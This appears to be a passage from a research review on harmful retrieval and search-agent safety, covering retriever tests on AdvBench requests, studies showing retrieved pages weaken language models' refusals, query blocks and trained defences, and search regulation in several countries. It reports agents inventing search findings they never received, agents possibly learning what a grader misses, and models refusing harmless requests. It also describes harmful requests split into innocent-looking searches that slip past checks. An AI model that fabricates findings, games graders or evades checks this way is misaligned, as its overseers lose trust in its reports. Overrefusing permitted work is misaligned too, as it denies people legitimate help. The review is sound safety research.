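*Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy, McGill University) tested six retrievers on 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. A language model wrote a document answering each request, and the researchers cut these documents into 1,796 short passages and mixed them with passages from Wikipedia. For comparison, they also tested the retrievers on ordinary factual questions that Wikipedia could answer.

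| Retriever | Right harmful passage first | Right harmful passage in top five | Any harmful passage first | Ordinary question answered by first passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 16% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| Contriever | 50% | 72% | 91% | 41% |
| Promptriever | 49% | 78% | 99% | 50% |
| BGE-en-icl | 53% | 78% | 94% | 63% |
| NV-Embed | 59% | 78% | 98% | 60% |
| LLM2Vec | 61% | 82% | 99% | 51% |

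The first column probably understates how well the retrievers did. AdvBench is repetitive, with 24 requests about bombs alone, so a retriever could be marked wrong for returning a passage that the model had written for a nearly identical request.

The team concludes that retrievers that are better at ordinary search are also better at harmful search. That is broadly true, but the correlation between the first and last columns of the table is only about 0.5, and much of that comes from DPR's poor result. BGE-en-icl was the best on ordinary questions but only third on harmful ones, while Contriever was the worst on ordinary questions and did about as well as Promptriever on harmful ones.

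Promptriever and LLM2Vec both started as language models with safety training, yet each ranked a harmful passage first for 99% of the requests, more often than any of the other retrievers. Safety training mostly teaches a model what to write, and a retriever doesn't write anything. Later training on relevance then rewards it for finding the closest match, whatever its content.

Promptriever can also follow detailed instructions about which documents to find. For 50 of the requests, researchers generated ten documents per request and wrote a detailed query for each one. Promptriever ranked the right document about third on average, so someone who knows exactly what they want can use such a retriever to find it among many similar documents.

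The team then gave the retrieved passages to language models. When Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, received ten passages retrieved by NV-Embed, an automated judge flagged 67% of its answers as harmful. But the team also instructed the model never to decline, and banned words such as "sorry" and "cannot". The 67% figure therefore applies when a user is actively trying to defeat the model's safety training. The model might well refuse an ordinary question accompanied by the same passages.

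### Does the passage matter or only the topic?

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the effect of giving a model the answer to a harmful question from the effect of giving it documents on the same topic. They collected 987 harmful questions that Wikipedia articles answer, and tested five fairly small open models on a balanced selection of 346. Each model got the questions with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless documents.

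Llama 3.1 8B answered 6% of the questions correctly with no documents and 41% when the documents contained the answer. It answered 4% correctly with documents that were on topic but lacked the answer, and almost none with random documents. All five models also gave the most harmful answers when the documents contained what the user had asked for. Unlike the other models, Qwen 2.5 7B gave more harmful answers with on-topic documents than with none, even when those documents didn't contain the answer. In one case it wrote that the documents lacked the information and then supplied the steps itself.

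This supports part of the argument for a retriever that refuses, because keeping the right passage out of the model's input usually made a large difference. In contrast to the McGill results, the study also found that the models best at using documents to answer ordinary questions tended to give fewer correct answers to harmful ones (a correlation of −0.70). Five models are too few to prove much, but some developers seem to have taught their generators to decline harmful questions while improving them, which nobody had done for the six retrievers.

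The 987 questions, 304 of them about explosives, also show that an encyclopedia can contain dangerous information. Some of the Wikipedia passages that the McGill team counted as benign may therefore have answered harmful requests too. A retriever that refused all such requests would prevent very little harm, because it would be hiding parts of an encyclopedia that anyone can open directly.

### Passages that were too easy to find

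The model-written passages probably made the McGill test easier than a search of the real web. Each passage came from a document written to answer one request, and some repeated the request's words. One document's title was identical to the request. Dangerous instructions on the real web might use technical terms, take up one paragraph of a long forum thread or never mention their purpose.

Retrievers may also favour the writing style of language models, which the McGill team notes as a possible limitation. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared human passages with model-written versions of the same content. Retrievers trained on relevance labels preferred the model-written version on nearly every dataset, while other kinds gave mixed results. Training Contriever on MS MARCO, a large set of labelled web queries,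 shifted its preferences towards model-written text. The McGill team used a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, so some of the team's 50% figure may reflect style.

A more serious weakness is that the McGill team didn't add harmless passages on the same subjects. Given a request about poisoning, a retriever could choose a passage written to answer it or whatever Wikipedia contained, but no safety leaflets or poison centre pages had been added as alternatives. The 99% figures therefore show that retrievers find what people ask for, but not that they would rank a poisoner's guide above good safety advice.

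Tests of whether chatbots refuse too much usually pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one that looks similar, a method that *Membrane* (2026) describes as established. A retrieval test could similarly pair each harmful passage with a human-written warning about the same products. Researchers could then record which passage ranks higher for a query that asks how to cause harm and for one that asks how to avoid it. The results on negation suggest that many retrievers would do badly.

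### Should someone build a retriever that refuses?

The McGill team wants future retrievers to be "unable to carry out such malicious requests" while remaining good at ordinary search. Three arguments support this goal. First, the web contains plenty of harmful material, and retrievers are getting better at finding it. Second, a generator's safety training may fail once the answer is in its input. Third, someone who uses a retriever directly is unaffected by a generator's refusals. The third argument is the strongest, though it also applies to ordinary search engines.

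The main objection, which also applies to query blocks, is that a query may not show who is asking or why. Nurses, novelists and poisoners may all ask how much of a drug is fatal, and the retriever has to serve all of them or refuse all of them. More training data can help it recognise dangerous subjects, but can't supply information about the user that the query leaves out.

Is such a retriever possible at all? Weller and colleagues proved that vectors of a fixed size can't produce every possible set of search results. If a retriever must be able to return any *k* of its *n* documents, with a gap of at least 2γ between the scores of those it returns and the rest, its vectors need at least

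log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

numbers, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* documents from *n*. With γ at 0.1, returning any 1,000 of ten billion documents would take at least 7,137 numbers, more than even the largest research vectors have. But a retriever that refuses doesn't need every combination. It needs to separate harmful material from the rest, which might take only a few extra numbers, so the theorem is not much of an obstacle.

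Teaching a retriever the distinction without damaging its ordinary search is difficult. Van den Elsen and colleagues trained a vector retriever on negation and raised its score from 11% to about 50%, but its ordinary search got much worse. For example, it began returning passages about the wrong famous people. Stopping the training at a better point reduced the damage, but the training still didn't help with another kind of negation, queries that ask for everything except one thing. Likewise, a retriever trained on one set of dangerous requests could fail to recognise requests with different wording.

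Researchers have had more success with pictures. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) retrained CLIP, a widely used encoder that gives images and captions comparable vectors so that a caption can be used to search for pictures. They paired harmful captions and images with harmless ones of similar scenes, then trained the encoder to move each harmful item's vector towards that of its harmless counterpart. With the original CLIP, the top result for 95.2% of harmful captions was a harmful picture. After retraining, the rate was 3.5% on the team's own test set and 14.4% on an older one. An earlier method, Safe-CLIP, had reduced the original 95.2% only to 62.9%.

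Searching in the other direction, with a harmful image as the query, still returned a harmful caption about 21% of the time. Retraining also reduced the encoder's accuracy at recognising photographs of food from 88% to about 80%, though its accuracy on most other image tests fell much less or even improved. So a retriever can be trained to avoid a category of content and remain useful.

ShieldCLIP learned to avoid certain kinds of content without any information about users' purposes. Its labels cover 28 categories, including blood and mental health issues. They came from automated classifiers, which agreed with human judgement on 86% of captions and 81% of images. Poppi and colleagues give the example of a harmless caption about an operating room that produces a disturbing surgical image, which a surgeon might want.

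ShieldCLIP returns a harmless picture as though it were the best match, rather than refusing openly. This may be ideal for a child but would mislead a researcher.

Nobody seems to have built a comparable retriever for written instructions. Work on text has tended to put the check outside the retriever. For example, one of the methods that *COMPASS* (2026) tests on search agents uses a separate language model to catch unsafe queries and skip retrieval. A separate model is easier to replace or switch off than a check built into every vector, and it can show a message when it blocks a query.

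### A hundred dangerous queries in ten million

Suppose, with invented figures, that a search system receives 10 million queries and that 100 come from people who mean to hurt someone. A check catches 90% of the dangerous queries and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

dangerous queries stopped = 100 × 0.90 = 90

innocent queries stopped = 9,999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

Only about one in 1,100 of the queries the check stops is dangerous. Its mistakes would also fall mostly on harmless queries that resemble the ones it is meant to stop, as happened with the old pornography filters. If one query in 50 is about drugs, chemicals, weapons or similar subjects, and all the mistakes fall on those queries, the check stops about half of the harmless ones.

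Changing the assumptions shows which improvements matter.

| Check | Dangerous queries stopped | Innocent queries stopped | Innocent per dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 90 | 100,000 | 1,111 |
| Catches every dangerous query | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous queries ten times as common | 900 | 100,000 | 111 |
| Wrongly flags only 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 11 |
| Narrow check on one kind of weapon | 20 | 480 | 24 |

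The ratio depends much more on how many harmless queries the system flags by mistake than on how many dangerous ones it catches. The last row shows a simple, narrow check that stops every request for full instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. If 500 of the 10 million queries ask for such instructions, and 20 of those come from dangerous people, the check misses 80 of the 100 dangerous queries but stops only 480 queries from everyone else.

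The harm at stake matters as much as the ratio. Suppose the broad check mostly concerns ordinary poisons. A successful poisoner kills one person, the document raises his chance of success by one percentage point, and nine in ten of the poisoners refused find it elsewhere. Refusing one dangerous query then prevents 0.001 deaths on average, and refusing all 90 prevents 0.09. If even one in a million of the 100,000 innocent refusals led to a death, perhaps because someone couldn't find out how to treat a poisoning, the check would cause slightly more deaths than it prevented.

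Suppose the narrow check blocks a document that would raise an attack's chance of success by one in 100,000, the attack would kill 10,000 people, and half of the dangerous users refused find the document elsewhere. Each dangerous query stopped then prevents 0.05 deaths on average, so stopping 20 prevents one. Refusing 480 students, novelists and researchers to prevent one expected death seems defensible, particularly if the researchers have another way to get access. If 99% of the dangerous users could find the document elsewhere, the same check would prevent only 0.02 deaths and would be much harder to justify.

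The same reasoning supports a narrow check on queries that state an intention to hurt someone. In both cases the designer needs a good reason to think that dangerous people are far more common among those refused than among searchers in general.

These calculations probably overstate how well the checks work, because they treat each query as coming from a different person. Someone determined can rephrase a blocked query and try again. If a check has an independent 90% chance of catching each attempt, a person who tries five versions has a 41% chance of getting at least one past it.

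It would also be hard to show that a check is as accurate as its designer hopes. To be reasonably confident that it wrongly flags fewer than one harmless query in 100,000, a tester would need to run about 300,000 harmless queries without a mistake. Somebody would first have to decide which queries were harmless, and automated judges often disagree about this kind of question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three automated judges label the same answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, each pair of judges scored between 0.47 and 0.66. One judge flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud and scams, and another flagged 16%. The judges were labelling full answers, which provide far more evidence than a ten-word query.

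The right assumptions also depend on who uses the system. Indira Saravanan and Fraser point out that the same information poses different risks depending on whether a trained intelligence officer, an ordinary adult or a schoolchild has it. In a hospital library, clinicians ask about fatal doses as part of their work, and very few of them intend to kill anyone. A check that made sense for a public search engine could stop thousands of their queries for every dangerous one, sometimes while a patient was waiting.

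## Does checking searches make AI search agents safer?

When a clinician asks an AI assistant about fatal doses, a language model reads the question before any search runs. That model has usually been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The McGill team got harmful answers from such a model by giving it passages written to answer harmful requests. Even harmless passages can make some models more likely to comply with dangerous requests, which makes harmful answers much harder to prevent by checking searches.

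### Safe documents and unsafe answers

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven language models 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered first on its own and then with five paragraphs that a keyword-matching retriever picked from Wikipedia. The harmful rate is the share of answers that a judge, here another AI model, labels unsafe. For Llama 3 8B, it rose from 0.3% to 9.2% with the retrieved paragraphs.

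Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, but only about 5% of the sets of paragraphs included a harmful answer. The rate of harmful responses rose for most of the models even when the paragraphs were safe.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

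An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers the model gave when the documents were safe. In some, it had misused harmless information, for example by turning an article about police GPS trackers into advice on avoiding pursuit. In others, it had added its own knowledge, despite an instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training mostly covers questions asked without documents, so the refusals don't carry over to the different task of summarising them.

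Gemma's low rates are misleading. It also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs, so it was probably bad at using documents. Testing librarians with dangerous questions raises the same problem, since it is hard to tell whether they are unwilling or unable to answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore counted the two kinds of refusal separately. When their models received random documents, more of the refusals were for lack of information, and those refusals may disappear once the retriever finds better documents.

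The 7.9% figure may be too high. A paragraph counted as unsafe only if two automated judges agreed, so some of the "safe" paragraphs may have contained answers. When the final answers were judged, a flat refusal was also easier to assess than a paragraph on a sensitive subject. The harmful questions also included requests for legal and tailored financial advice, which were among Llama 3's weakest areas even without documents. Those requests might also be a concern, but not the same kind as questions about bombs.

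### Warnings that make models more compliant

An ordinary test of a search agent can't show what went wrong, because the agent chooses its own queries and pages. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, held the page fixed instead. They matched 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and scored each page for its relevance and for whether it opposed or enabled the requested act. They tested eight small open models, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

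| What the model received | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.80 |
| The request with a relevant page pasted in | 2.47 |
| The request, after which it fetched a relevant page | 2.66 |
| A relevant page first, then the request | 2.44 |
| The request, after which it fetched a page opposing the act | 2.25 |
| The request, after which it fetched an irrelevant page | 1.72 |

The share of answers rated 3 or more rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% when the model fetched a relevant page. Even pages that warned against the act raised the average score for seven of the eight models, clearly for five. Irrelevant pages didn't raise scores, so neither the extra text nor fetching a page seems to be enough to raise them.

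Nawal and colleagues think that a page on a dangerous topic brings out what the model already knows about it, whatever the page's tone. They tested this on two Qwen models by estimating the probability that an answer would begin with a refusal. For the smaller model, that probability was 83% without a page and 18% with a warning page. When the researchers replaced the warning page's key terms with neutral words but kept its disapproving tone, it rose to 65%. The direction of these changes is convincing, but their sizes are uncertain because the researchers report using 50 requests whose answers the warning page had made worse, but elsewhere count only 26 such requests among the 100 they sampled for this model.

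The effect depends heavily on the model. Qwen 2.5 7B had one of the largest increases from warning pages, while the increases for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B were not statistically clear. Qwen was also the exception in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test of on-topic documents that lacked the answer. Much of the research on search agents uses Qwen 2.5 7B, so that research may overstate the problem for other models.

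Models were slightly less harmful when they fetched the page before receiving the harmful request, perhaps because a model that has started a task tends to finish it. Designers could use this order when a user pastes in a link, but it is less useful for ordinary search, where the system needs the request to know what to look for.

These findings make document filters less promising. Nawal and colleagues ran the pages through Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, which flagged 39% of the pages that directly enabled the act and 19% of those that opposed it. A stricter filter would catch more of the enabling pages, but to remove the whole effect it would also have to hide the safety warnings.

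### A query block that barely helped

Zhan and colleagues tested both kinds of check on agents that could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to three times before answering. The table gives harmful rates for Qwen 2.5 7B on one set of 919 harmful requests.

| System | Harmful rate |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 16.2% |
| Model with documents always added | 44.3% |
| Search agent | 29.1% |
| Search agent tuned for accuracy | 32.4% |
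| Tuned agent with a document filter | 31.7% |
| Tuned agent with a query block | 30.5% |
| SafeSearch training method | 2.2% |

The search agent did better than the model that was always given documents, probably because the agent could choose not to search. A larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) barely changed when it became an agent, from 10.5% to 11.8%.

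The query block reduced the tuned agent's rate by only about two percentage points. One reason is that the block stopped the search but still let the model answer, so the model could give dangerous information it had learned in training. A block should lower the rate more for a model whose developers kept such material out of its training data.

Another reason may be the tuning, which followed a recipe called Search-R1 that rewards an agent for correct answers but never for saying it doesn't know. When Chandradevan and colleagues had their search tool refuse on unanswerable trivia questions, a Search-R1 agent declined to answer less than 1% of the time. In 72% of its wrong answers, its reasoning described findings it had never received. Blocking a query will probably do little to stop such an agent from answering.

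Zhan and colleagues also found that harmful answers were more common when an agent had searched, and most common when at least one query was unsafe. The unsafe queries may not have caused the harmful answers, because an agent already inclined to help with a harmful request is also more likely to search for it. The weak effect of blocking unsafe queries suggests that this inclination mostly explains the correlation.

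### Training the agent instead

The SafeSearch training method works by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on many examples and gets a numerical reward for each attempt. Zhan and colleagues mixed about 79,000 trivia questions with 12,000 harmful requests. Leaving aside a scaling factor and a small penalty for bad formatting, the reward on a harmful request was

reward = answer score + 0.01 × (v₁ + 0.9v₂ + 0.81v₃)

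The answer score was −1.5 for an unsafe answer and between 1 and 4 for a safe one, depending on how helpful it was. Each *v* is the score for one search, which was +1 if the query was safe and −3.5 if it wasn't.

When the researchers rewarded good answers but didn't judge the queries, the harmful rate was 8.9% instead of 2.2%. So rewarding good answers accounts for most of the fall from 32.4%, and judging the queries adds a smaller but useful reduction. The trained agent also ran searches for only 22% of the harmful requests, down from 73%.

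The 2.2% is probably an underestimate. The same AI model graded the agent during training and in the test, so the agent may have learned what that grader misses. Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed with human judgements more often (94% of the time, against 89% for the original grader), put the rate at 7.2%. On a set of requests written to trick models, for instance through role play, the rate was 15.7% by Claude's grading and 1.9% by the original grader's. Even so, the training worked far better than either check. Claude put the harmful rate of the agent tuned for accuracy at 34.5% on the first set.

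### A second study is kinder to query blocks

*COMPASS*, from a team at Zhejiang University, tested the same kinds of check on two models and compared the checks with a new training method, also called COMPASS. The method explores many possible sequences of searches that lead to a harmful answer, finds the first risky step in each and trains the agent to prefer a safer step. The figures below are harmful rates averaged over three test sets, including the one in the previous table.

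| System | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 45.9% | 19.1% |
| Search agent | 52.1% | 27.3% |
| Agent with a document filter | 45.4% | 22.2% |
| Agent with a query block | 43.5% | 20.5% |
| SafeSearch training method | 20.0% | 24.8% |
| COMPASS training method | 18.0% | 14.6% |

The query block removed all of the harm that search added for Qwen and about five-sixths of it for Llama. The COMPASS paper still concludes that the checks are only a partial remedy, because the harmful rate remains very high at 43.5%. Most of that rate isn't due to search, though, so the fairer comparison is with the model alone.

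The averages overstate how much of the increase from search the block removes, because they include requests written to trick models. On those requests, the block cut the Qwen agent's rate from 86.8% to 70.2%, although adding search hadn't raised it. On Zhan and colleagues' 919 plainer requests, the block removed about 40% of the increase from search for Qwen and 20% for Llama. In Zhan and colleagues' own test, it removed about 12% of the gap between the tuned agent and the original model. The COMPASS figures come from agents without accuracy tuning, which may explain the difference.

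The query block made Llama safer than the SafeSearch training method did. On the plainer requests, Llama was slightly more harmful with SafeSearch training than without it (18.6%, against 16.4%). The accuracy half of the training probably caused this, because tuning Llama for accuracy alone raised its average harmful rate to 43.9%. A developer who doesn't need the extra accuracy might therefore do better with a simple query block.

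This comparison isn't entirely reliable, because the COMPASS team trained models with the SafeSearch method itself. Its SafeSearch-trained Qwen model had a harmful rate of 18.7% on the test set where Zhan and colleagues reported 2.2%, and the use of a different judge probably explains only part of that gap. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the average harmful rates for Qwen were higher for both methods, but COMPASS still had the lower one, at 27.8% compared with 31.7% for SafeSearch training.

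The checks were also slow. They used a large language model to read every query or document, and on one test set they made the agent take up to 11.6 times as long.

### When every search looks harmless

An agent can split a harmful request into several searches that each look ordinary. If someone asks it to find a former partner who moved away to escape him, it might run one search about an employer and another about a neighbourhood, both common topics. RAND's study of public maps left out this kind of combination.

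At each step, the agent works from the user's question and everything it has thought, searched for and read so far. In these tests, the query block checked only the new query, and the document filter checked only the new documents. If a harmful purpose is evident only from the user's question or from several searches combined, neither check has the evidence to detect it. Making the checks stricter would mostly block other people's ordinary searches.

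The obvious improvement is to give the check more context. Nawal and colleagues gave Llama Guard the user's request together with the page, and it flagged 86% of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. When they replaced the harmful request with a neutral one and kept the same pages, it flagged only 35%, so its judgments depended mostly on the request. Designers therefore have good reason to check the user's own question as well as the queries an agent derives from it, since the agent may turn an openly harmful question into innocent-looking searches. Checking the question won't help when a user hides his purpose from the start.

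A check on the finished answer has the most information to use. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, such a filter left 5.1% of the agents' answers harmful, compared with 47.1% in the main experiment, which had no filter. It also wrongly flagged 21% to 25% of acceptable answers, which would be too many for a library.

### What stricter models cost

Safety training can also make models refuse more harmless prompts. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, compared a 7B reasoning model with two versions that had extra safety training. The original refused 1.6% of the harmless prompts in a test called XSTest, while the versions with extra training refused 36.4% and 41.2%.

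Most users would see far fewer refusals than that, because XSTest consists of harmless questions with alarming words in them. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that models with added defences consistently refused a larger share of XSTest prompts than of 1,000 ordinary user queries. But toxicologists and crime novelists often ask questions like those in XSTest.

AI models also refuse some legitimate requests from people who defend computer networks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 requests to AI models from an authorised competition in defending computer systems. The models refused 12.2% of them. They refused about 30% of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11% of similar requests without them. The keyword filters of the 1990s made the same kind of mistake, though language models can also use the rest of the sentence.

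How often search agents refuse harmless requests depends a lot on what their training rewards. Zhan and colleagues gave their agents 300 harmless prompts that sound risky. The basic search agent refused 5.4% of them, and the one trained with the SafeSearch method refused 12.1%. When the training left out the reward for helpfulness, the agent refused 27.3%. Some of the 12.1% may not be true refusals. In one case the agent declined to explain how to imitate a dangerous chemical reaction for a video, but offered to suggest safe alternatives.

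Zhan and colleagues reported no such results for the query block. Both they and the COMPASS team used trivia questions to test whether it spoiled ordinary use. Such questions hardly ever look dangerous, so accuracy unsurprisingly stayed about the same. Refusal rates also don't measure all the harm to a toxicologist whose search is blocked. The agent would probably still answer her, but from memory and without sources, and she might not realise that it had skipped the search.

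### Do newer models have the same problem?

Most of these experiments used small models that were already old by the end of 2026. Larger and more carefully trained models seem less vulnerable. In Nawal and colleagues' tests of closed models, warning pages raised the harmfulness score by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, but by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. But Wikipedia is an easier test than the open web, which, as Zhan and colleagues point out, has more dangerous material that would be harder to filter.

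The evidence on 2026 models is mixed. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) gave models questions with no proper answer and found that search made them abandon correct refusals more often than it corrected their mistakes. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B improved overall with search but still abandoned a fifth of its correct refusals. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) put models including GPT-5.5 inside agents built for scientific work, and harmful answers became more common in some combinations of model and agent and less common in others. So developers can't assume that a model will be as safe with tools as it is without them.

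For the strongest models, the search tool may be the wrong place to intervene. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined 3% of Chandradevan and colleagues' unanswerable questions when the search tool refused, and 17% when the tool returned ordinary results and the developer put an instruction in the system prompt. Both rates are low, but they suggest that instructions influence these models more than a failed search does.

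### What developers have published

Developers' rules help explain why outsiders know so little about commercial models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser didn't test any because their questions would have broken the terms of service, and they didn't want to be banned. They urged researchers with access inside the companies to run the test and publish the results.

Developers acknowledge that agents bring new risks. COMPASS cites the 2025 system cards for OpenAI's deep research agent and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as highlighting these risks and the need for safeguards within the model itself. System cards are reports that developers publish on a model's tests and hazards. Published rules also tend to put the strictest checks near the answer, as with Microsoft's filter on model output and Google's stricter rules for search features.

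A system card would be more informative if it reported how often the same model gives harmful answers with search on and with search off, and how often it refuses harmless questions in each case. A third test, with search on and dangerous queries blocked, would show whether the block reduces harmful answers enough to justify any additional refusals of harmless questions.

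## Who should control what a search system withholds?

Even if all developers published such figures, they would still choose what their models refuse. Legislators, search companies, and the libraries and schools that run search tools could make some of those choices instead, but each has different information.

| Who decides | What they know | Whom they answer to | How others can overrule them |
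|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Which harms worry the public, but nothing about a particular search | Voters | A court ruling or a later vote |
| Search companies | The query, the documents and a few facts about the user, such as location | Shareholders, advertisers and regulators | A regulator, a court, or users who switch |
| AI and cloud providers | The text that reaches their model, often without its setting | Shareholders and business customers | Customers who change the settings or the supplier |
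| Libraries and schools | Their collection, their readers and whatever a reader tells them | Readers, parents and funders | A governing board, a funder or a court |

In AI search, the people who know the readers best usually have the least control over what is withheld. A hospital librarian knows that nearly everyone who asks about fatal doses is a clinician, but the cloud provider's filter may apply the same rules to her readers as to any chatbot's users. When a filter blocked searches on the Tulsa massacre in 2025, librarians couldn't change it.

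Companies also have a reason to refuse too much. El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, argues that AI companies turn down controversial requests to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Newspapers may report a harmful answer, but a historian who gets no answer probably leaves without complaining. People who use a library's search tool didn't choose it and can't easily replace it.

Libraries and schools can censor too, especially when a funder or a group of parents is watching. POPLINE's staff blocked the search term "abortion" without an order from their funder. Still, a bad decision by one library affects fewer people than a bad decision by Google, and the library's readers can try another library.

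### Britain's rules for links and answers

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires search companies to use proportionate systems to minimise the risk of people encountering illegal content in their results. If children are likely to use the service, the company must also protect them from some legal material. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a briefing for members of parliament, lists terrorism, child sexual abuse, drugs and weapons offences among the priorities. A page explaining which household products are poisonous together is normally legal, so the Act gives companies no reason to hide it from adults.

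The Act defines search results as content that a search engine presents in response to a request, which can include written answers as well as links. The *Register of categorised services* from Ofcom, the regulator, lists ChatGPT's search feature and Facebook's Feed Deep Dive alongside Google Search and Bing. These services have extra duties because each has more than 7 million monthly users in the UK. For the two AI tools, the duties cover search content but not necessarily everything else the tools generate.

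Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) says a chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. The government acknowledges that two equally risky chatbots can therefore face different rules. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), published on 8 December, asks how the government should use a new power to close this gap. The consultation runs until 26 January 2027.

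If a query block stops the search and the model answers from memory, it isn't clear whether the answer still counts as search content. If it doesn't, a company could reduce its duties by searching less, even if the answers were just as harmful and had no sources.

Ofcom also publishes codes of practice, and a company that follows them counts as complying with the duties the codes cover. A June 2026 draft of Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) lets companies remove illegal content from the results or rank it lower. When designing their systems, companies should consider how severe the harm could be, how much illegal content the site holds, and users' interest in any lawful material that would disappear with it. According to the law firm Reed Smith's running summary, *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, an updated code came into force on 30 September.

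### Australia, the European Union and the United States

Australia relies on industry codes that its eSafety Commissioner registers and enforces. In June 2023 the commissioner put off her decision on a draft code for search engines and asked the industry to revise it to cover generative AI. The version she registered that September covers AI features built into search.

A second Australian code, on pornography, extreme violence and similar material, took effect on 27 December 2025. It gave search companies six months to introduce age checks for people who are logged in. Accounts that probably belong to children get the strictest filter. A child can avoid the age check by logging out, but the search engine blurs explicit images by default for people who are logged out.

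The European Union's Digital Services Act puts more emphasis on oversight. Every year, a search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it creates and pay for an independent audit. Those risks include restrictions on free expression as well as the spread of illegal content. The Act's rules on explaining removals and hearing appeals were written for services that host users' content, so they don't clearly apply to search results.

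European regulators have treated AI answers in a large search engine as part of the search service. In March 2024 the European Commission asked Google and Bing how they were managing the risks of generative AI. A standalone AI search tool takes on the same duties as those search engines once the Commission designates it as a very large search engine. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU.

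American law mostly protects a search company's choice of results. In 2011 a group of New York writers and activists sued the Chinese search engine Baidu for leaving their pro-democracy work out of its American results. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2014 because he considered Baidu's selection of results to be speech protected by the First Amendment. Congress would therefore have trouble ordering a search engine to show or hide a lawful document.

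It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects AI answers in the same way. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she wasn't prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. A company might therefore have more protection for its list of links than for the AI summary above it.

### Why legislate at all?

Companies withhold results under political pressure even without a law. Google and Microsoft restricted results for child abuse images in 2013 after David Cameron publicly demanded it, but users had no statute to read or challenge. Legislation at least makes companies' obligations public. It also keeps careful companies from losing users to less careful competitors, and it protects people who aren't customers, such as the children in abuse images.

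Voluntary efforts also leave gaps. In Ofcom research from October 2026, as summarised by Reed Smith, 20.3% of searches for pornography across AI and ordinary search returned links to sites that appeared to have no age checks or UK blocking. Ofcom tested companies' developer interfaces, so children using the ordinary products may see different results.

These arguments work best when legislators can define the material precisely and people have little legitimate reason to read it. They are much weaker for a category like "dangerous information", which could include much of a chemistry library. A vague duty backed by a large fine encourages companies to remove anything doubtful. British fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

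### How search censorship works in China

China shows what can happen when a government makes companies responsible for blocking a broad and shifting list of subjects. *Missing Links* (2023), a study by Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, found more than 60,000 rules for censoring results across eight search platforms there, including Baidu, Microsoft's Bing, and the search functions of social media and shopping sites.

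Some rules removed every result. Others limited results to approved websites, so a user who searched for a political subject could see a normal-looking page of only official sources. Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more searches. Foreign ownership evidently didn't make Bing more permissive and may have made it more cautious, although counts of rules don't show the company's reasons.

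A democratic country could use the same methods for good purposes. A search engine might show only poison centres and health services when someone asks about an overdose, which would help most people who ask. But once the software exists, adding another subject is technically easy. Independent courts and a free press make that harder to do secretly, provided someone outside the company can find out about the change.

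Governments can also influence AI companies without passing a law on search. In July 2025, the Trump administration announced that federal agencies would contract only for language models that were "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral" (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*). A company that wants government contracts has a reason to guess what officials mean by those words.

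### Offensive questions and dangerous ones

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, objected when Microsoft's AI search began refusing questions that contained slurs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bing Chat and ChatGPT-4 Reject Queries That Mention Kike Hernandez* reports that Bing refused to discuss the baseball player because his nickname, typed without its accent, matches an insult for Jews. Bing also refused questions about the origin of another slur and about a book by Volokh's co-author that has a slur as its title.

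Volokh's main argument is that rules against saying slurs exist to avoid offending listeners, and a computer can't be offended. This argument would apply even if the filter never mistook a reference to a ballplayer for an insult. He thinks a search engine should help people learn about every subject, including offensive ones. He also warned that if people accept such blocks in AI search, the same reasoning will extend to ordinary search.

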